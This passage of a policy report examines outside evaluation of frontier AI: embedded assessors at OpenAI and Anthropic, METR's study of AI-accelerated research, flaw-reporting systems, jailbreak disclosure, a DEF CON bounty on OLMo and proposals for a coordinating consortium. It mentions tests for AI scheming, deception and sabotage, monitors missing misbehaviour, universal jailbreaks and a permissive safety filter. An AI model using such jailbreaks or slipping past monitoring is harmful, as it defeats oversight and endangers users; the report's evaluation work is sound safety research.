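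Under a special rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might verify this from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that no document supports.

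In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors appear to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR proposed in October.

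OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise. Mowshowitz agrees with them, even though he calls the four assessors good picks and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme. But how much the restrictions matter depends on what an assessor is trying to find out. METR may be able to use the records of a single training run to determine whether OpenAI's monitors missed misbehaviour in that run. It can't learn from those records whether staff are worried about a different run, or whether the company ignores its own alerts. Private conversations and internal messages are most useful for finding problems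 that nobody has thought to ask about.

The terms have at least improved since the summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August. On site, the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose that OpenAI had made redactions, whereas Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

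### METR's study of Anthropic's research

Before the October arrangement began, METR was already studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build a better model, which then helps build the next one even faster, evaluators have less time to check each model. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains has two parts:

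1. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against model theft and full monitoring of its internal AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached it. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

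METR had less information for an earlier review in May, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and imprecise questions. METR could identify the weak argument but not establish how fast the research was going.

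For the new study, a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, on internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing data, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR published the results on 5 November.

The main estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on this index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

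The estimate depends on the method. According to Lorica, other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, or 13 to 35 months of progress in a year. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, or about 17 months. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

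METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Employees who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These ratings are weak evidence because they came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

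Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold remains uncertain, because METR's range extends well below and well above two. Cotra thinks it has. She works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted report. Anthropic wrote in an investor filing the week the study came out that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The study would have been much weaker without internal data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. University groups testing public models could not have made this comparison, however many of them there were.

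However, readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers must largely trust METR's judgment that nothing obvious would slow progress over the next year.

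Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study. In October it announced narrower terms for redaction, so later reports may contain more evidence. Until then, readers have to trust METR's judgement on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. A second team with the same access could check that judgement, which is a reason to admit more than one evaluator even if developers can admit only a few.

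### How much six people can see

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had drawn a comparison with bank examiners, but Krell noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He said six researchers with employee-level access will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and some things will go unreviewed.

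The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point about volume. METR and Redwood's investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

But a small team can still find serious problems, as METR's single researcher did at Anthropic in three weeks. For a rough estimate, suppose a company has five serious flaws in different parts of its systems, and evaluators examine a random 10% of those systems and recognise any flaw they come across. They have a 41% chance of finding at least one flaw, but on average they miss 4.5 of the five. If they examine 30%, the chance rises to 83%, but they still miss 3.5 on average.

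Experienced evaluators would do better than this because they choose where to look, although they may also fail to recognise some flaws. A finding from a small team is good evidence of a problem, but a clean result is weak evidence about the parts the team didn't examine. Krell would judge the programme by whether Anthropic increases the number of embedded staff as its models become more capable. Such an increase would answer much of his objection without spreading the work over many organisations, provided that evaluators can find enough people, which METR has struggled to do.

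### The same names at both companies

METR is the only evaluator in both companies' embedded programmes, but some other outside testers also work with both companies. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research* page, and Anthropic gave Apollo early access to Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio is another.

An evaluator who has seen two companies' monitoring systems has a better idea of what good monitoring looks like, and can apply the same method at both. But a mistake in the method would affect both assessments. OpenAI's programme provides some protection against this, since METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour connected with training and might catch each other's errors. Otherwise, its four assessors mostly address different questions, so they add breadth more than they check one another's work.

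Using the same evaluators repeatedly also weakens the security argument for having only a few. The Straits Times notes that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Each evaluator is one more person who knows a company's secrets, but an evaluator who works at two competing companies knows the secrets of both. The developers could require METR to use a separate team at each company and bar the teams from sharing confidential details with each other. That would reduce the danger, but it would also remove some of the benefit of comparison and require more staff.

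More developers may soon want embedded evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea, though the pledge six companies signed in September doesn't require them to give evaluators the same access as employees. If Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each took in a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the four teams would need another 24 people in total. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing to embedded work. Deeper scrutiny of a few companies would then leave fewer experienced people to test the models themselves.

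## The case for opening testing to many evaluators

Embedded assessment may occupy the most experienced evaluators, but many other people could test a model once it is on sale. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, has led several proposals to involve them. In a talk on one of these proposals, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, he estimated that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in so many languages that a developer's own testers probably can't speak them all fluently. He wants lawyers, doctors, journalists and ordinary users to report the failures they notice, in addition to the testing that developers and their chosen evaluators already do.

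### What a small group can miss

Evaluators with similar training and interests tend to look for and overlook the same problems. Suppose any one team has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. Four teams that work in completely different ways have a 76% chance of finding it between them. If all four use the same methods and miss the same things, the chance stays at 30%. Real evaluators fall somewhere between these extremes. Advocates of open testing haven't measured where, so this part of their case rests on reasoning and examples.

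*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that outside researchers found in models after release. Some involved languages for which little training data exists, and others let customers remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two cases in which lawyers filed court papers containing case law that a chatbot had made up. A test for deliberate misuse would have missed this problem because nobody was attacking the system, but a lawyer testing the chatbot might well have checked the citations.

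Companies' terms of service and the law discourage skilled people from testing AI systems from outside. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. A company could also sue researchers under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers.

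Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with safety research. The sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred entirely, so it can't show how many capable testers are missing.

### How a report would reach every affected developer

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a plan for reporting flaws in AI systems. The plan comes from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. For example, a pharmacist who finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses when patients ask in Portuguese would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the company policy it violates. She should also say how often the dangerous answer appears, because a model can answer the same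 question differently each time.

Under a safe harbour, a developer promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. In a 2024 paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose adding a technical safe harbour, under which the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would give them a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise not to take legal action covers civil lawsuits, but only governments can offer protection from criminal charges.

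The pharmacist would then send her report to a Disclosure Coordination Center. This new body would pass it to every developer whose system might have the same flaw, and to others who could help, such as app makers, companies that host models and government agencies. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) justifies this step by noting that systems with similar training data or designs often share flaws. The center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public.

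Part of this now exists as software. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a person who finds a flaw has to contact each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say this could take a day or more when a flaw affects a dozen organisations.

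FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the person completes at least six fields, can add up to about 30, and chooses who should receive the report. The report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

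When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demo, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws and suggested improvements to the form. FLARE-AI's developers have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, leaving that for future research.

### Where software security is a poor guide

These proposals borrow heavily from software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) takes as its model CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken in reports of software flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Google paid $12 million in one year, according to Longpre's talk. In 2022 the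 US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers.

The comparison works well for sharing reports, but less well for fixing flaws. A software engineer can often find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no such line of code to correct, so its developer can instead retrain it or add a filter, but the flaw may return when somebody words the request differently. Stricter safeguards may also block more harmless requests, as they did in GPT-6 Astra.

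Google has argued that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws, since a filter may stop one family of attacks within days, while a tendency to invent court cases may persist through several generations of models.

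This makes it harder to decide when to publish. A 90-day deadline puts pressure on the company and protects users when a fix takes weeks, but if no fix exists after 90 days, publishing the details gives everyone a working attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed, and withhold the full prompts and the harmful answers. Users would then learn that a weakness existed without getting instructions for exploiting it.

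It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a flaw. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, somebody who asks ten times has a 5% chance of seeing it, and somebody who asks 300 times has a 78% chance. A screenshot of one bad answer could therefore come from a model that fails constantly or one that almost never does. Anyone judging such a report needs to know how many attempts and failures there were, and to decide what failure rate is acceptable for that use.

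### A public bounty at DEF CON

McGregor and colleagues ran into this problem in August 2024, when 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants looked for behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims no model could live up to. A panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation.

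The participants submitted 200 reports in two days. The panel sent most of them back at the first check, usually because a report showed one example of a known type of failure and no sign of a wider pattern. It eventually paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted, but the payments allow a rough estimate. The panel offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. One security engineer earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for his overall work. If all the other payments were $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 reports, or 10 to 55% of the total. At the upper end, most of those reports would have earned $50.

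The panel introduced the $50 award to keep people motivated, but participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, so after the first day it paid for jailbreaks only if they demonstrated a more general failure. Both the original standard and the change frustrated the security engineer, but after several discussions with the panel he learned to produce the systematic evidence it wanted. His progress suggests that outsiders can improve quickly with feedback, though the judges spent a lot of time giving that feedback.

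The reports led to changes. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the institute changed the documentation to rule out that use. The change warned users but did not improve the model's legal advice. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the model's safety filter was more permissive than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed OLMo to refuse, which OLMo might not do, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal.

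OLMo was far less widely used than a frontier AI system, and its staff sat in the same room as the people reporting flaws. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would probably get a more mixed set of reports and could not offer as much individual help.

### A benchmark built by students

A smaller project, *AI4Math* (Peñaloza Perez, Lopez Orozco and colleagues, 2025), produced a reusable test of 105 university-level problems in Spanish, covering seven areas including algebra, geometry and probability. Latin American science and mathematics students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, wrote the problems in a mentorship programme. Each problem had a single clear answer and a step-by-step solution, and other participants reviewed it. The team had limited funding and used public tools.

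The team gave the problems to six models in Spanish and English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model therefore had four scores, and there were 2,520 answers in total if each model answered each problem once in every setting. The best three models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, scored above 70%. Results varied between areas of mathematics, especially in geometry and probability. The team found inconsistencies between the two languages that an English-only test would have missed.

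With 105 problems, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The students also tested their problems on GPT-4 and removed those that were too easy. This was sensible, but it may have put models closely related to GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage.

The models are now old, so the project is more useful as evidence that students can build a test than as a ranking. Lopez Orozco, Cruz Soto and Peñaloza Pérez later used its problems to examine the reasoning of six models, including the newer Grok-4, and had GPT-4-Turbo grade the responses. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because reviewers can check an answer without dangerous knowledge or special access. Students would find it much harder to write a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

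### PeerBench and secret questions

Once test questions become public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a community-run system called PeerBench that would work like a supervised exam:

- Contributors write questions and keep them secret. They first publish a hash of each test, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.
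- Models take the test in identical sealed environments that record every question and answer.
- Reviewers see a small random sample of the questions to check their quality.
- In each round, the system retires some questions and replaces them. Retired questions become public and no longer count towards new scores.

Contributors and reviewers build reputations, and contributors with better records have more influence on the results. They can lose reputation or a deposit for breaking the rules. Any company, university or independent team could enter a model if it paid for the computing power.

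The PeerBench proposal, published in October 2025, presents the system as an addition to open benchmarks and calls for more research on its incentives, governance and reliability. A prototype was already online at publication, but it can't show that hundreds of strangers would keep questions secret or that reputation scores would identify good reviewers.

Closed models also pose a practical difficulty, because a developer is unlikely to hand its model's weights to a community-run test centre. The PeerBench design lets developers connect their own servers, but the developer then receives the questions as soon as the test runs. Using each question only once limits the damage but means constantly writing new ones. Publishing retired questions would be unwise if they dealt with biological weapons.

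### What developers allow now

Conditions for outside evaluators have improved in some respects since 2024, when, according to Stanford HAI, none of seven leading developers comprehensively protected third-party research. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, who thought the safe harbour's scope was still unclear.

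HackerOne (2026), a security company that runs bug bounties, has since published a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt for AI research. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy for security researchers. It protects people only when they test a company that has adopted it, and it is unclear whether any frontier developer has done so.

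Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main developers' reporting routes in August 2026. Both have a personal interest in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has had trouble reporting jailbreaks himself.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement; no publication without consent, even after a fix |
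| Anthropic | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement; publication after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Bounty for the same weapons risks | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No guarantee of action |
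| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A safety email address | No published process |

Google's security programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines, according to the FLARE-AI survey, but sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report of a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

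Anthropic's two programmes show that a developer can choose much more open terms. Its cybersecurity programme lets people report a jailbreak to other affected companies, but it is unclear whether its non-disclosure agreements for weapons risks allow this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Stricter rules on weapons may also have a safety reason, since a leaked answer could remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. But this would justify keeping the answer secret, and hardly a permanent ban on telling another developer that its model has the same weakness.

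### Lateness, quality and misuse

Most open testing happens after release, when a model may already have caused harm. It also can't detect risks inside the company, such as the faults in monitoring that METR found at Anthropic. Advocates mostly accept these limits and see open testing as an addition to earlier tests. Some failures appear only when people use a system in ways the developer never considered. A report after release can still protect future users, and the developer can check whether its next model has the same flaw. Outsiders could do more before release if developers gave them early access, but that access would need security suited to the test.

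Poor reports are a more immediate problem. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) found that companies often received reports about problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that could trick one model. At DEF CON, most submissions failed the first check. But outsiders also find serious flaws. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models.

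Developers would therefore need a way to find the serious reports without reading every weak one in full. McGregor and colleagues recommend ranking testers by past success, as commercial bounty platforms do, and publishing examples of good reports. Reputation systems work well for regular testers, but they could give the lowest priority to a first report from a nurse or a speaker of a rare language, the kind of people open testing is supposed to bring in.

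Easier reporting could also make the shortage of reviewers worse. If a report takes half an hour to review, one organisation needs 100 hours to review 200 reports, and 12 developers each reviewing all of them from scratch need 1,200 hours in total. FLARE-AI saves time for the person reporting, but it could multiply developers' work unless somebody sorts the reports first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to grade each jailbreak once, against a common standard, before alerting the affected companies. Each company would still have to test the flaw on its own models, and some reports require rare expertise. McGregor and colleagues had legal specialists available at DEF CON, and they suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

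The last worry is that protecting researchers would also protect people who want to do harm. The 2024 proposal deals with this by judging conduct afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules could not claim the safe harbour. Universities or nonprofits could also vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse through the accounts they approve. Meta already uses the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. If a model is on sale, a criminal can open an account and ignore the terms, so legal threats mainly deter people who care about obeying the terms.

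A collection of unfixed flaws would be a more attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still gets a copy, and a leak from any of them could expose a weakness that the others haven't fixed. Sending the pharmacist's report about wrong doses to 12 companies carries little danger. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions is more dangerous to share, so a coordinator might reasonably send the full prompts only to developers whose models are affected and who can keep them secure.

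## The case for a coordinating body that assigns the tests

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks would act only after somebody had found a problem. Other researchers want a body that acts earlier and decides who tests which system. It would vet evaluators in advance, track which teams are free, match each test to people with the right skills, and stop teams from duplicating some tests while others go undone. Supporters can accept both that few organisations are ready for deep access and that outside testing needs more people. They argue that extra evaluators will be of little use unless somebody organises them.

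### What separate deals leave undone

At present, developers negotiate with each evaluator separately. If six developers each wanted the option of using any of 20 evaluators, they would need 120 agreements on security, confidentiality and publication. If each developer and evaluator instead signed common terms with one intermediary, 26 agreements would be enough. A developer has little reason to sign 20 agreements when it can return to the two or three evaluators it already knows, so new evaluators are left out.

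Separate deals also leave developers and evaluators without a full view of who needs testing and who is free to do it. A developer knows when its own model will be ready, but may not know that a rival's model will reach the same evaluators that week. Confidentiality agreements can stop evaluators telling each other what they are testing. A university group with three people free in June has no central body to notify.

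Teams that can't see each other's plans will sometimes duplicate work and leave gaps. If ten risks needed a test and ten teams each picked one at random, three or four of the risks would on average go untested. A coordinator could cover all ten with the same teams. Real evaluators reduce the overlap by specialising and talking to each other, but following the same funders and headlines increases it. Some overlap is useful, because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. A coordinator could choose which results are important enough to repeat.

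The best argument for a coordinating body is that it could break a deadlock that keeps capable groups from testing. Most groups won't prepare until a developer promises them a model, which developers won't do for an unprepared group. A coordinating body could vet a university group once, have it practise on models already on sale, and pay it to be on call for, say, four weeks a year. Nobody appears to have tried this with frontier AI systems, so it is unclear how many groups would accept.

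### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, set out a detailed plan for such a body. They were concerned with risks to whole nations or to large systems such as supply chains and financial markets. They listed six third-party evaluators known to the public in September 2023. In their view only one, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective research, and the others had strong ties to the developers. They described several failures of coordination:

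- There were too few kinds of evaluator. Access favoured people who already knew the developers, and people from the same circle might neglect risks such as the concentration of political and economic power.
- Nobody steered the effort. Half of all evaluators might study deception while none studied long-term planning by AI systems, and teams had reason to prefer risks on which they could make quick progress.
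- Competition could lower standards. If a law required approval from any accredited evaluator and developers could choose, the most lenient evaluator would attract the most customers.
- Evaluators had no shared channel for results, so a team that discovered a dangerous ability had to warn others through personal contacts or publications.

The danger of lower standards is also an argument against simply opening testing to more organisations. If one evaluator in five were too lenient, a developer choosing among three would have a 49% chance of finding at least one that was. With ten to choose from, the chance would be 89%. More choice helps the public only if someone other than the developer chooses, or if somebody enforces a minimum standard.

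Under the proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a large system, and the consortium would classify the system, mainly by the computing power used to train it. Systems at the limit of what anyone had built would count as "frontier", and those comparable with an earlier generation as "fringe". Fringe systems would face equally strict tests, but evaluators could use established methods, and commercial or automated testing platforms might do much of the work. This would free the most skilled people to test frontier systems.

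The consortium would divide the tests of a frontier system among several evaluators, each accredited for particular risks. Every evaluator would write a report recommending approval or rejection. If one of them found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn other developers and evaluators, update its standards and perhaps coordinate a pause in development. It would also set the prices of tests, so that low pay didn't leave any risk without evaluators.

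The consortium might hide evaluators' identities from the developer so that they could reject a system without worrying about losing future contracts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted this was realistic, because people in the field know each other and could guess who had done a specialised test.

The plan makes only modest use of idle capacity. If the accredited evaluators had more frontier systems than they could test, the consortium would find academics with suitable skills to join their teams. University groups would be a reserve, with no accreditation of their own. This may be sensible for dangerous tests, but it does little for groups that want to try a different approach.

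Gruetzemacher and colleagues left several hard questions open, including who would pay. Fees from developers could make the consortium dependent on them, and governments that funded it could threaten to cut its budget. One possible model was CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Even with pooled funding, somebody would still have to set the budget.

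It was also unclear whether developers should vote on the standards that would bind them. The paper suggested that members with a conflict of interest could belong without taking part in decisions. Fixed prices might break US competition law, even for nonprofits, unless the government made an exception. An international body could include more viewpoints, while a national one would be easier to set up and better able to enforce its decisions. If support was weak, the consortium could start with one willing developer and a few evaluators, or only write standards.

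No body with the powers they described appears to exist. Their list of evaluators is out of date, and several governments now have their own testing institutes. But they thought developers' freedom to choose their evaluators was the failure most likely to lower standards, and developers still have that freedom. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators for the embedded programmes they announced in autumn 2026.

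### Matching a test to an organisation

A coordinator would need rules for deciding who is suited to a test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer a set of rules for building tests, which is a separate job from running them. The two can be hard to keep apart, because people often need to know how somebody built a test to interpret its results, and some tests need adjusting for each model. The paper compares four ways to organise the work:

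| Who builds the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI safety institute | Secure, independent of developers, can use classified information | Expensive; does little to develop other evaluators |
| An institute with hired experts | Adds specialised skills and keeps access to classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Third parties with grants | Freedom to experiment; several teams can repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
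| The AI developer | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less outside control |

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing between them. Some concern the risk, including the expertise it demands, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the organisation has an incentive to prevent the harm. Others concern the method, including how much model access it requires, its cost, the technical skill it needs, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works.

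To sort the organisations, the decision-maker first rules out those that can't build the test. It then asks which of the rest would be fastest and which are independent enough for a risk of that importance. If a capable organisation's interests differ from the public's, the decision-maker also asks whether and how quickly a public body could detect a faulty test.

One of the paper's examples is a test of whether a model could help somebody develop a biological weapon using public information. A suitable method is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a relevant task. To pass the first step, an organisation needs people who know the biology, but it doesn't need classified information or great technical skill. It also needs little access to the model, unless the developer plans to release the weights. The authors assume that developing the test would be fairly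 cheap. A university department, a specialist nonprofit, a government institute and a developer could all pass this step.

The second step narrows the choice of who should build the test. Because the possible harm is very great and a developer benefits from a reassuring result, the developer shouldn't be the only one to build it. A model could help with a weapon in many ways, and nobody knows which is most likely, so it helps to have several teams with different ideas. The paper concludes that public bodies should fund a number of third parties, and might also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

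A small change in the question can change who should run the test. Building a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and extensive access to the model. Only government institutes and related public bodies are likely to pass the first step, and the paper assigns the test to them. A coordinator who sent every biology test to the same organisation would therefore assign at least one of these tests to the wrong organisation.

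The example also shows why a coordinator should assign the design and the running of a test separately. An uplift study may take little effort to design, but somebody has to recruit participants and supervise them, possibly for weeks. Several universities could submit designs, and one organisation with the staff and premises could run the best of them.

The criteria have no fixed weights, so two officials could agree on every fact and still choose different organisations because one cared more about speed and the other about independence. The criteria also don't cover which organisations are free in the week when a model arrives. Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework isn't detailed enough to make every decision, and they expect the answers to change as risks and methods develop.

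The paper also proposes that government institutes act as brokers. An institute could negotiate access to a model on an evaluator's behalf, which would make the evaluator less dependent on the developer and let the government see the contract. It could also take on some of the evaluator's legal liability for the first few years, because small groups may otherwise feel pressure to sign bad contracts. The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI. These organisations might gain from the measures, but their staff also know the difficulties first-hand.

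### The agreement with Scale AI

The United States tried a limited version of this in February 2025. Its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chose Scale AI, which mainly provides training data for AI, to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that Scale was the first third-party evaluator with this authority. Scale and the institute would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could test its model once and share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

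Testing each model once and sharing the results could save a lot of work. If ten institutes each spent two weeks on the same basic tests, they would use 20 team-weeks, while Scale AI would need only two. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that couldn't keep up with demand. But developers didn't have to take part or share their results, so they could withhold bad ones from the institutes. The planned subjects, such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, were also quite different from the dangerous abilities that worry most evaluators. And because Scale was the only authorised evaluator, there were no tests to divide among organisations.

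The agreement doesn't seem to have become the main route for testing frontier AI systems. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) cited the company's work with CAISI on new methods as a success, but did not give the number of models tested. It also stated that the US government still had no standing, independent ability to evaluate new models. The same month, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new agreements under which the government could evaluate models itself before release.

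Scale's independence had also become doubtful. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's competitors now have a reason not to send Scale their unreleased models. A coordinator that relies on one commercial evaluator can lose it when an AI developer buys a large stake in it.

Scale now proposes a broader scheme that would need no new law or agency. The government would choose which risks to test for and commission third-party evaluators to build and run the tests. Developers would formally agree to give early access, and government experts would then interpret the results. This is close to what supporters of a coordinating body want, although Scale would presumably be among the companies commissioned.

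### Standards without assignments

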